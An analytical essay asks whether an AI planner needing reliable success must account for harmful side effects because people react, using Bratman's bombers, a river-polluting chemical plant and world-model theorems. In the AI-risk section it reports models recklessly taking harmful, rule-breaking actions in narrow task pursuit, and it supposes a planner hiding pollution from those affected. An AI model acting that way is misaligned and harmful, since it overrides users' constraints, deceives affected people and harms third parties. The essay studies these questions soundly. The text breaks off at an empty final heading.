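# Does the need for a plan to succeed make an AI system take its side effects into account?

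## Plans, goals and side effects

Planning means choosing actions by working out beforehand what they would lead to. Since the early decades of artificial intelligence, engineers have built computer programs that plan, and the AI agents that companies now sell for office work and programming carry out plans with many steps. Almost any plan has side effects, which are changes its maker did not set out to make, and some of these are harmful. For example, a new road built to shorten the drive to work may also flood a field.

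People who worry about AI want to know whether a capable system would take its harmful side effects into account if nobody had made it care about them. According to one argument, it would have to, at least in part, because harms provoke people, who then get in the way of its plans. How far that argument holds depends on what a planner does, what makes an effect a side effect, and how much of the world a planner must examine before it acts.

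### What a planner does

A *planner* is a system that searches for a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal. A *route* is one candidate sequence. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how planning seems to the person doing it. The person pictures a situation, imagines performing some act in it, "sees" the likely outcome and evaluates it. In a machine, the same process has a generator that proposes a route, a model of the world that predicts where the route leads, and a goal test that checks whether the predicted result meets the goal. If the route fails the test, the planner proposes another.

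Dennett's own example is a midnight snack. He suspects that there is leftover turkey, mayonnaise and a beer in the fridge, and bread in the breadbox. His simple plan to put them together works, but it relies on a great deal of knowledge that nobody notices using, such as the fact that a hand holding the mayonnaise jar cannot also spread with the knife. Dennett argued that we credit him with intelligence because he would have acted differently had the facts been different. He would have left the turkey alone, for example, if told it was poisoned. A Sphex wasp lacks this flexibility and repeats its burrow-checking routine until it is exhausted.

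*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a widely used account of planning in AI systems. A system does "agentic planning" if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out plans for achieving them, and carries those plans out. The Go program AlphaGo does this, but thermostats and balls rolling downhill do not, because they produce their results without modelling them. Carlsmith's definition requires less than many ideas of an agent do. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its objective, and it need not be helpful to think of it as maximising expected utility, which would mean choosing the action whose possible results, each weighted by its probability, score highest on a single scale of value. A system can therefore plan well while making few comparisons between possible results.

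### Means and side effects

A *means* is an effect the planner brings about because it helps to reach the goal. A *side effect* is an effect of the plan that is neither the goal nor a means to it. The best-known illustration is a pair of wartime pilots in the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). *Double Effect*, an Information Philosopher web page that reprints the passage, traces the pair to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by Jonathan Bennett.

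Both pilots want to help win the war by dropping bombs that weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children inside. Both missions would kill the children and weaken the enemy by the same amount.

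Terror Bomber's plan uses the deaths as a means, so it would fail if he found the school empty. Strategic Bomber expects the deaths as a side effect, but his plan would still work if the school were empty, because it weakens the enemy by destroying the plant.

He has not overlooked them. In Bratman's telling, he "has worried a lot about it" and has concluded that the harm, though significant, is smaller than what the destruction of the plant will contribute. An agent may fail to foresee a side effect, foresee it and disregard it, or foresee it and worry about it, but in each case the effect plays no part in the plan. Bratman's tests for whether an agent intends an effect therefore depend on what the agent goes on to plan and attempt because of it, not on whether the agent thought about it.

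Bratman used the distinction to explain the psychology of the two pilots, but moral philosophers had long used it to judge whether causing a harm is permissible. The doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that the doctrine does not excuse a harm merely because the agent foresaw it without intending it. The good must also be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible. A doctor may not, for example, treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the death is foreseen and not intended. Calling a harm a "side effect" describes how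 it relates to a plan but leaves open how bad it is and who is responsible for it.

In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci objects that the story underdescribes what the two men believe. If they agree about what causes what, then each knows that bombing the plant would do as much for the war as bombing the school, and it is unclear why Terror Bomber sets out to kill children. If they disagree, the moral difference between them might come from their beliefs. Di Nucci's target is the doctrine of double effect, and the definitions of means and side effect survive his objection. But the objection also shows why it is hard to infer a plan from the outside, including a machine's. Different predictions and different lists of alternatives can lead to the same flight path and the same bombs, so an observer who sees only the damage cannot tell which effects the plan needed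 to succeed.

### Searching for a plan and ranking outcomes

Suppose the house in Dennett's snack example has a sleeping baby and a fridge door that slams, and the turkey is someone else's lunch for tomorrow. The goal is to have something to eat within ten minutes.

One way to choose a route is *bounded plan search*, which means looking through some routes for one that meets the goal well enough, without comparing their other effects. The hungry man thinks of the turkey sandwich, predicts that it will be ready in five minutes, and gets up. If P(G | r) is the probability of reaching goal G by route r, and t is the threshold that counts as good enough, he accepts a route as soon as P(G | r) ≥ t, a condition that has no term for the baby or the lunch.

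The other way is *full outcome ranking*, which means ordering all possible outcomes, with all their effects, from best to worst and choosing by that order. He now has to rank a sandwich with a crying baby and no lunch for tomorrow, dry toast with a sleeping baby, going to bed hungry, and every other way the night could turn out, including details like crumbs on the floor. Since he cannot be sure which outcome a route will produce, the usual method is to assign each outcome o a value U(o) and pick the route r with the largest sum of P(o | r) × U(o) over all outcomes. Each outcome includes whether the baby sleeps, so the calculation takes the baby's sleep into account.

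Planning for a goal differs from ranking full outcomes in how much of each outcome is compared, not in how thorough the search is. A planner could examine a million routes and take the one most likely to succeed, yet compare them only on their chance of success. It could also have a longer goal test ("something to eat within ten minutes, without waking the baby") and reject routes that fail it, without ranking a woken baby as better or worse than a stolen lunch. Each added condition makes the choice depend on a little more of the world. Full outcome ranking is the extreme case, in which the choice takes every part of the outcome into account.

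No real agent can work out all the side effects of its actions, and Dennett's essay opens with a fable that shows why. A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to infer that pulling the wagon will also bring out the bomb. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions as well as the intended ones. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is still making deductions, just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of irrelevant ones until it too runs out of time.

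Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes its original, narrower form as a puzzle about how to write down in logic what an action changes without also writing down the countless things it leaves alone. Researchers have largely solved that puzzle, but they still debate the wider question of how any thinker with limited time finds the consequences that matter. Full outcome ranking is therefore best treated as an idealisation. Actual planners, human or artificial, predict some effects and miss others, which may include important ones.

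### What this has to do with AI risk

For an agent that ranked whole outcomes, the distinction between means and side effects would seem to matter little. It would rank the two bombers' outcomes equally, because the same number of children die in each and the enemy is equally weakened. How the deaths contributed would affect the order only if the ranking included it. The ranking might give the deaths no weight, but the agent would still have compared an outcome with them to one without them and judged the two equal. That indifference is alarming, but it differs from never having considered the deaths.

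An agent that only searches for a plan that works can leave the children out altogether. Its goal test does not include them, and if its model of the world is coarse enough, neither do its predictions. This is the idea behind *reckless misalignment*, in which an AI system causes grave harm by disregarding side effects, without seeking power. (Carlsmith calls behaviour "misaligned" when the designers did not intend it and it arises from problems with the system's objectives rather than a lack of skill.) Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar definition in September 2026, when it described recklessness in some of its models as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. The company had taken a similar view of an earlier model that spring. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows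 when it's breaking the rules* quotes it as fairly confident that the worrying behaviour reflected attempts to solve the user's task "by unwanted means", with no unrelated hidden goal.

Anthropic's definition of recklessness includes both a system that fails to foresee a harm and one that foresees it and carries on. Better prediction might help a system that overlooks harms, but it would do little for one that already notices them.

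The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sees current systems in much the same way and describes them as having "bounded misalignment". ("Bounded" here refers to how far a system strays from its task, not to bounded plan search.) He writes that today's models may follow a task's literal wording but miss its intent, or may be so eager to finish that they break constraints any user would have taken for granted, but that they mostly do not pretend to work on the task while pursuing something else. He finds this somewhat reassuring, because models without a shared secret agenda can monitor one another. He also thinks that such misalignment may well lead to extremely harmful outcomes as people give AI systems higher-stakes work.

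Most of the literature on AI catastrophe has focused on *power-seeking* rather than side effects. Power-seeking means gaining or keeping control over people or resources because it helps to reach a goal. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, and notes that power-seeking has had far more attention than the other mechanisms. Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, meaning active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. He contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms when it should also supply town B. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system is not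 hacking into more computers to improve its calculations or resisting the engineers who come to take it off the grid.

Carlsmith considers the grid system much less dangerous because the harm it does is easier to contain. A system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. Nuclear contamination, he observes, is hard to clean up but does not resist removal. The argument is good where people have time to notice and respond, but weaker where they have already given a system a great deal of power or where the damage is quick and permanent. Bales, writing about AI accidents in general, makes the related point that when AI underpins complex, interconnected systems, a failure can bring down the whole system and not just one component.

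The two threat models also overlap more than their names suggest. Turner (2022) began his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, from the problem of making AI systems avoid side effects, and he mainly expects massive impacts to come from agents that gather resources. His example is a superintelligent theorem prover that turns the planet into computing hardware to be surer of its proof. The hardware is a means to that goal, while the ruin of everyone living on the planet is a side effect, as unwanted and unneeded as the deaths at the school in the Strategic Bomber case. The example is still a case of power-seeking because gaining control over resources is part of the prover's plan.

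Researchers disagree about whether flawed objectives would usually lead that far. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned, so an argument for human disempowerment needs a much stronger kind of misalignment. A planner that doesn't consider every option can also overlook dangerous routes to its goal, just as it can overlook harmful side effects. Carlsmith himself allows that a capable planner might pursue a bad objective without ever considering routes that involve seizing power, though he suspects that training a system to skip those routes, when it knows enough to see their use, would be "a delicate dance".

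An AI agent may not be able to ignore the harms its plan causes for long, because the people it hurts may get in the way of its goal. Similarly, a man getting a snack at night has a reason to close the fridge door softly, even if he has no feelings about the baby's sleep and has never ranked one possible night against another. If the door slams and wakes the baby, he won't get to eat his snack.

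## The argument, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published in full the argument that a planner must allow for harms because people react to them, but most of its steps appear somewhere in the literature on planning, philosophy or AI safety. It runs as follows:

1. Something pushes the planner to succeed reliably.
2. Its side effects provoke reactions.
3. Some of these reactions can defeat its plan.
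4. So a planner that succeeds reliably must predict them.
5. To predict a reaction to a harm, the planner must represent the harm, which means that its model of the world must contain something that stands for it.
6. So harms influence which route the planner picks, even if it never ranks whole outcomes.

Lines 4 and 6 are inferences, and the other four are assumptions.

### A chemical plant beside a river

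Suppose a planner has the goal of getting a chemical plant running by a fixed date. Route A dumps the plant's waste in a river, where it kills the fish. The engineering has a 0.95 chance of being ready in time, but there is a 0.40 chance that the people who fish the river will win a court order stopping the work before the date. Route B treats the waste first. The extra equipment lowers the chance of being ready in time to 0.90, but the chance that a court stops the work falls to 0.02.

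A planner that ignores reactions compares 0.95 with 0.90 and picks route A. A planner that allows for them multiplies the chance of being ready by the chance that no court steps in, treating the two as independent:

| Route | Ready in time | No injunction | Plant running by the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dump the waste | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B: treat the waste | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 |

The planner picks route B, and the fish survive, even though it gives the fishery no value. The fish affect its calculation only because their deaths would lead to a lawsuit. If the fishers moved away, route A's chance of success would go back up to 0.95, and the planner would dump the waste.

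### How reliable the plan has to be

Several things could lead a planner to succeed reliably. Training may reinforce plans that worked, developers may drop systems that fail, or a user may refuse any plan that is too unlikely to succeed. None of these requires the planner to find the best possible plan.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave a reason to expect such pressure on systems that do long, difficult jobs. Long plans keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them must be good at noticing obstacles, getting past them and returning to its target. A reviewer of the essay replied that people could decline to build AI systems that pursue distant goals on their own, for example by keeping humans in the loop, but granted that there are economic pressures to build them. Since companies already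 sell agents that carry out long tasks, the assumption is reasonable for at least some systems.

The required probability of success matters too. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes BURIDAN, a program that accepts a plan once its probability of success reaches a threshold set by the user. In the paper's example, a robot has to pick up a block, and there is a 0.3 chance that its gripper is wet. It grasps the block 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% of the time with a wet one, so reaching for the block without drying the gripper first works with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. The user has set the threshold at 0.9, so BURIDAN adds a step that dries the gripper. This step works 80% of the time and raises the plan's probability of success to 0.923.

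If the user had asked for 0.8, the program could have stopped at its first plan and done nothing about the wet gripper. Kushmerick and colleagues point out that a plan can be good enough despite a threat if the threat is unlikely. With a threshold of zero, the program doesn't need to consider any subgoals.

The same is true of the plant. A planner that needs only a 0.50 chance of success accepts route A, which has a 0.57 chance, as soon as it finds that route. A planner that needs 0.85 rejects route A and keeps looking until it finds route B. Both planners predicted the lawsuit, but only the stricter one changed its plan because of it.

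The developers' measure of success must also count the failures that side effects cause. If they train the planner in a simulation that contains no fishers, or score each plant before the court case is over, Route A will appear to succeed 95% of the time. The planner will then learn nothing about injunctions, however hard its developers push it to succeed.

### Reactions that can stop a plan

It may seem obvious that side effects provoke reactions, but much of the research on planning assumes that they don't. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, note that classical planning, a standard branch of the field, normally rules out actions by anyone except the planner. They define a side effect as any change to the world that the plan causes and the goal did not ask for. (Their definition is broad enough to include some means.)

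Klassen and colleagues' main example is a robot truck that crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily squares, so if the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts them off from a tree, a pile of wood and a fountain that they may want to reach. The animals get their turn only after the truck has finished, so nothing they do can stop it, and it has no reason of its own to clean up. The researchers had to give it one by adding a score that counts the goals it has put out of the animals' reach. The direct route puts all three out of reach, while a route on which the truck cleans some squares behind it blocks only one.

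An effect is *plan-relevant* if it changes the probability that the plan succeeds. The oil is not plan-relevant, because the animals move too late, but it would be if the beaver could block the truck halfway to the factory. The argument therefore holds only if someone or something responds to the harm while the plan can still fail. The response need not involve anger or even a person. In Dennett's fable, the robot R1 pulled its spare battery out of a room along with a bomb, and the explosion ended the plan without anyone objecting.

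The argument assumes only that *some* reactions can defeat a plan. Many cannot, because they come too late or the people who object have too little power. Evidence on real disputes suggests that the 0.40 in the plant example is high. Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental conflicts and defenders*, analysed 2,743 conflicts over projects such as mines and dams, using a database built by academics and civil society groups. Protesters helped to halt the project in 11% of cases, and in as much as 27% where they mobilised early, protested in several ways and went to court.

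With an 11% chance of an injunction, route A would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.89, or about 0.846. That is still worse than route B, and just below the 0.85 that one planner needs. Route A is the better choice only if the chance of an injunction is below about 7%.

The comparison is rough. The database covers only projects that people had already mobilised against, so a planner that did not know whether anyone would object should expect less trouble than these figures suggest. But Scheidel and colleagues counted projects that protesters helped to halt, whereas the fishers only have to delay the plant past its deadline.

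### Predicting the reaction and representing the harm

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how a planner can predict reactions. The planner builds a tree of possible futures from the present situation, following the interaction between the agent and its environment step by step. A chess program does this when it works out how its opponent could reply to each of its moves. Estate agents do something similar when prices are unstable, because they have to anticipate how their partners' behaviour will change to close a deal.

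According to line 4, a planner *must* predict reactions to succeed reliably. Many planners do not succeed reliably. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, lists among their failings "happy-path" strategies, which work only if nothing goes wrong. An agent using such a strategy would choose route A and lose in court two times in five. Its failure would not count against the argument, which concerns only planners that succeed reliably.

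A more serious difficulty is that a planner can sometimes cope with reactions it never predicted. It could dump the waste, lose the lawsuit, install the treatment equipment and carry on. Soares describes a system that keeps getting past obstacles, and this planner fits that description as well as one that foresees the obstacles does. Trial and error works when failures do little damage and there is time to recover, but it doesn't help with an injunction that arrives a month before a fixed date. Some theorems show that an agent that reliably achieves enough different goals must contain a model of its environment, but further argument is needed to show that the model must include how people will react.

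Line 5 moves from the reaction to the harm itself. Dennett made a similar point about ordinary actions such as making a sandwich. He argued that information about the side effects of our possible actions "must be used", even if we are not conscious of using it, because otherwise our smart behaviour would be "sheer luck or magic".

The planner might learn only that untreated waste leads to lawsuits, without representing dead fish in its model. It would still choose route B for this plant and others like it. But if another plan involved pumping water out of the river during the spawning season, the planner would not expect the same fishers to sue. Line 5 is therefore stronger for planners that meet unfamiliar situations than for those that repeat familiar ones.

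Even then, the planner only needs to represent the harm in enough detail to predict the response. It has to represent the fishers' lost catch, but not whether the fish suffer or a rare mussel dies out. Its model may also be inaccurate, and *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) points out that a plan can then have real side effects that the model fails to predict. If the waste also seeps into a village's wells and the model leaves out groundwater, the planner won't predict that the villagers will join the lawsuit.

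### Representing a harm, acting on it and avoiding it

The plant example shows that a planner can represent a harm without the harm affecting its choice, and that the harm can affect its choice without the planner avoiding it.

The planner that needs only a 0.50 chance of success represents the harm. It predicts that the fish will die and the fishers will sue, and it lowers its estimate of route A's chance of success from 0.95 to 0.57. It still picks route A, as it would have if nobody fished the river, so the harm did not affect its choice.

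The planner that needs 0.85 rejects route A because people fish the river, and would have accepted it otherwise. The harm is therefore a *considered factor*, something the planner represents and lets influence its choice of route, whether or not it gives that factor any weight for its own sake. The planner has estimated only the probability that the plant will be running by the date. It has not ranked whole outcomes or evaluated whether a river with fish in it is better than one without.

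Whether the planner *avoids* the harm depends on what other routes it has. Suppose the treatment equipment is so unreliable that route B has only a 0.55 chance of being ready in time. Route B's overall chance of success drops to 0.55 × 0.98, or about 0.54, and a planner that takes the route most likely to succeed goes back to dumping the waste, even though it expects the dead fish and the lawsuit. Or suppose another route dumps the waste but keeps the fishers from finding out until the plant is running. The harm would influence the choice of that route too, since without the harm there would be nothing to hide, but the river would be just as polluted.

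At most, then, the argument shows that harms affect the planner's choice of route. They do so only if some routes provoke more trouble than others and the difference is large enough to change which one the planner accepts.

### The cake and the cocoa powder

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains the closest published argument to this one. Its example is a baker who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The baker has milk, eggs and flour but no cocoa powder, and sets out to get some. Getting the cocoa is an *instrumental goal*, which the baker pursues only because it helps with something else. The cake is the *terminal goal*, which the baker wants for its own sake.

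If the baker smashes the eggs or melts the oven while rushing out for cocoa, there will be no cake. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an instrumental goal comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the rest of the plan. The terminal goal has no such constraints, so the baker does not mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

The baker protects the eggs without valuing them for their own sake, much as the planner protects the fish. But the baker needs the eggs, whereas the plant has no use for fish. The fishery matters to the plan only because other people depend on it and can go to court. The argument from reactions therefore covers more than the cake example, since it can apply to things that are useful only to others, but only as long as those others can fight back. One reader of the essay remembered a friend playing loud music in the woods at night, far from other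 people. Most of the group thought it was harmless, but the reader worried about the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees, which couldn't make anyone turn it down.

Both arguments also stop applying once the goal is reached. The planner's goal is to have the plant running by a certain date, so it could store the waste in tanks until then and empty them into the river the next day. A lawsuit at that point would not affect the goal, just as the oven melting after the cake is done would not affect the cake.

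Comments on the essay also raise a problem for line 4. One commenter distinguished two ways of keeping a subgoal from ruining the larger plan. An agent can check each action in advance for conflicts with the final goal, or it can limit itself to small, local, reversible changes. Checking takes much more work when an agent pursues many subgoals at once, because it has to check the combinations too. According to another comment, people respond to an agent's actions in such complicated ways that it may be impossible to quantify damage to its reputation. The agent might do better to be overcautious in general and think through the exceptions one by one.

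Line 4 is too strong as it stands. An overcautious planner might avoid a lawsuit from the fishers because it never puts anything in a river, without having predicted that they would sue. A reliable planner must either predict the reactions that could stop it or follow habits that happen to avoid them. If it relies on such habits, its model need not include the harm to the fishery at all. It is unclear how many planners could succeed this way. The commenter who drew the distinction expected checking to be more common in simple situations, and thought that fixed constraints usually turn out to be "either brittle or crippling".

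Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a restaurant where many chefs share a kitchen, and draw a more hopeful conclusion about AI from it, which their readers disputed. The chefs do not know what customers will order next, so they have a reason to leave the kitchen usable.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, built a similar idea into an agent's rewards. Their agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later in the same environment. A baker with that reward would look after the oven even after taking out the cake. Rewarding an agent for keeping options open could also give it an incentive to stop other people from changing things, which the method aims to avoid. The protection comes from the designers, though, and does not depend on whether anyone can obstruct the agent. It covers the fishery only if the designers include a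 future task that needs live fish.

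## Whether reliable success requires a model of how people react

The argument from reactions depends on line 4, the claim that a planner that succeeds reliably must predict who will get in its way. Control theorists long ago asked a more general question: must a system that controls its surroundings well contain a model of them? People usually take Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) to mean that any good controller is a model of what it controls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that, under this theorem, even a controller that does the same thing in every situation would count as a model. They proved a more informative theorem, about agents that can achieve many different goals.

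### An agent that can achieve many goals

The theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the two together determine a fixed probability, P, for each possible next state. If the action is dumping waste in a river and the next state is one in which the fishers have sued, P is the chance of a lawsuit. A *world model* here is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. The theorem also requires that the agent have at least two actions and be able to get from every state to every other.

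A goal is a state to reach or an action to take now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, whose *depth*, n, is the number of goals in it. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues measure competence by a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

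Given such an agent, an observer who sees only which actions it chooses for which goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability. Theorem 1 limits how far the estimate can be from the truth:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent could dump waste in the river, see whether the fishers sue, put everything back as it was and try again, 100 times in all. The observer gives it a goal it can meet by winning either a low bet, that the fishers sue at most r times, or a high bet, that they sue more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of the bets.

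A good agent takes whichever bet is more likely to win. If the true chance of a lawsuit is 0.10, that is the high bet when r is 9 (a 55% chance of winning) and the low bet when r is 10 (a 58% chance). The observer raises r one step at a time, sees the agent switch at 10, and concludes that the agent expects about 10 lawsuits in 100 tries. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has a margin of error.

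Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard of competence. The method still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest. They caution that the theorem shows that an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

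### Common reactions and rare ones

If an agent can handle goals up to depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, then (n − 1)(1 − δ) = 90. For a lawsuit with probability P = 0.10, the limit on the error is √(0.18 / 90), or about 0.045. An observer could therefore tell from the agent's choices that the chance of a lawsuit is roughly 5% to 15%.

For a reaction with P = 0.001, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent may have missed the reaction entirely. This is because a reaction this rare has about a 90% chance of never happening in 100 tries, so the agent takes the low bet even when r is zero. It would do the same if it believed that nobody could ever sue. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence and write that imperfect agents need only learn the more common transitions. But a rare reaction can still be serious, as when a government closes every plant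 the company owns.

The failure rate also allows a planner to be ignorant of more common reactions. In the chemical plant example, treating the waste gives the best chance of success, 0.882, so a failure rate of 0.1 requires the planner to succeed with probability at least 0.9 × 0.882, or about 0.794. A planner that knows nothing about lawsuits dumps the waste and succeeds with probability 0.95 times the chance that no court steps in. It meets the standard as long as the risk of an injunction is below about 16%. It would still pass at a risk of 11%, the share of environmental conflicts in which protesters helped to halt a project, but would fall well short at the 40% risk in the original example.

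### Short-sighted agents and agents that see only part of the world

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. If it must meet every goal with its next action, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals place no limits on what the probabilities could be.

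The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. An agent that chooses partly by chance must still encode the probabilities if its failure rate is below one half, but the limit on their error is looser. With goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit for the reaction with P = 0.10 rises from 0.045 to about 0.085. Cifuentes also showed that, for agents that don't act at random, either-or goals with just two alternatives are enough to reveal the model.

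The extension to partial observation is limited. The goals refer to the true state of the world, including what the agent can't see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent's best strategy is to choose a bet and then wander at random until the right events have happened, which works only because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if success counted for less the longer it took. An agent whose goals refer only to what it observes also might not need to know the true probabilities.

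Both limits matter for the plant, because it has a deadline and its owners may judge success by a report on a screen. A planner that aims at a good report needs to predict a lawsuit only if the lawsuit would show up in the report.

### From many goals to one

The planner in the plant example has a single goal, which requires much less knowledge. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much less. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about a world learns which policy is best for collecting one particular reward there. For a very broad class of rewards, the observer gains exactly one piece of information per state, namely which available action is right. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the same world consists of 1,900 independent probabilities.

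A good plan also tends to avoid trouble, so its success gives little evidence about what the planner believes would happen if it didn't avoid it. A planner that always treats its chemical plants' waste might be badly wrong about what dumping leads to, and the plants would still open on time. To find out whether an agent knows the chance of a lawsuit, an observer has to give it goals such as getting sued more than nine times, which nobody running a chemical plant would do.

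*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the theorem for agents that are competent at some things and not others. It first proves that if goals can be arbitrarily long, an imperfect agent that looks only at the current state and its goal will fail badly at some goal. The paper then shows that if the agent does well at bets about one transition, its choices must reflect an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere.

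The table applies each result to goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1.

| What the agent is good at | Largest error for P = 0.10 | Largest error for P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| All goals, never acting at random (Richens and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| All goals, possibly acting at random (Cifuentes) | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Bets about this one reaction (Lu and colleagues) | 0.017 | 0.006 |

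Even the tightest guarantee for the common reaction leaves the rare one undetected.

Lu and colleagues also tested how an agent plans with an incomplete model. They gave it such a model of a 625-cell maze and used their method to find which transitions it understood. When they put a key and a door at those places, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal path. When they put a pen and paper at places that had failed the check, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. They observe that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever is irrelevant to the task. So a planner needs to understand the fishers if every practical route to its goal depends on what they do, but it may remain ignorant of them if an easy route avoids the river.

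An earlier theorem fits the plant example more closely because it concerns one task under changing conditions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent keeps doing well at a task when someone alters its environment, it must have learned a causal model, which can predict the results of interventions as well as what usually occurs together. The model only has to cover what affects performance on the task. A planner that builds plants beside many rivers and in many jurisdictions would have to learn how fishing and the law affect its chances of success.

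The proof, however, covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the environment, such as classifying images, so it leaves out cases where the planner's own waste provokes a lawsuit. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

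Yamin and colleagues studied agents that aren't told which kind of environment they are in. Imagine two rivers that look alike when the planner arrives, but people fish only one of them. At the fished river, treating the waste succeeds with probability 0.882 and dumping it with probability 0.57. At the other, dumping succeeds with probability 0.95 and treating with probability 0.90. If delays don't matter, their theorem implies that a planner whose chance of success is within 0.025 of the best at both rivers must remember something that differs between them. This could be just whether it saw any boats. A planner that treats its waste everywhere falls 0.05 short of the best at the unfished river, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it doesn't need to know which river is fished.

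This supports a narrower claim than line 4. A planner has to distinguish between situations that call for different actions if treating them alike would cause a greater loss than it can tolerate.

### People who adapt and harms that last

The proof of Theorem 1 uses bets in which the chance of a lawsuit is the same on the hundredth try as on the first, but real people learn. Fishers who lost their first case may hire a better lawyer, or give up on courts and block the plant's gates. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem for systems that work alongside others, where partners keep changing what happens next and simple prediction treats those changes as noise. It proposes adding an explicit model of the other agents, so that the system can simulate how they would respond to a plan before carrying it out.

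Counting people's memories as part of the state of the world might keep the probabilities fixed, as the theorem requires, because fishers who have lost a case would be in a different state from fishers who have not. But the number of states would become enormous, and the planner could no longer get from every state to every other, because it can't make people forget that it poisoned their river.

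An AI system can also deal well with people without predicting what they will do, as the overcautious planner does when it never puts anything in a river. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to test whether language models understand other minds, distinguishes predicting what others will do from acting well around them, and points out that an agent's policy need not involve predicting others.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also rules out irreversible harm. The proof requires the agent to return repeatedly to the same starting point, which it can't do once a species has died out or a person has been killed. Even a deadline breaks the assumption if the date is part of the state. A planner might well know how people would respond to a permanent disaster, but the theorem can't show that it does, and the planner couldn't have learned this by causing the same disaster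 repeatedly and watching what followed.

Richens and colleagues conclude that where no one can feasibly learn an accurate model, an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks and will have to learn partly as it goes. This applies to predicting people as much as to predicting any other complicated part of the world. If human reactions are that hard to predict, line 4 could still be true, but few planners would be reliable enough for it to apply to them.

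### Where the model is silent

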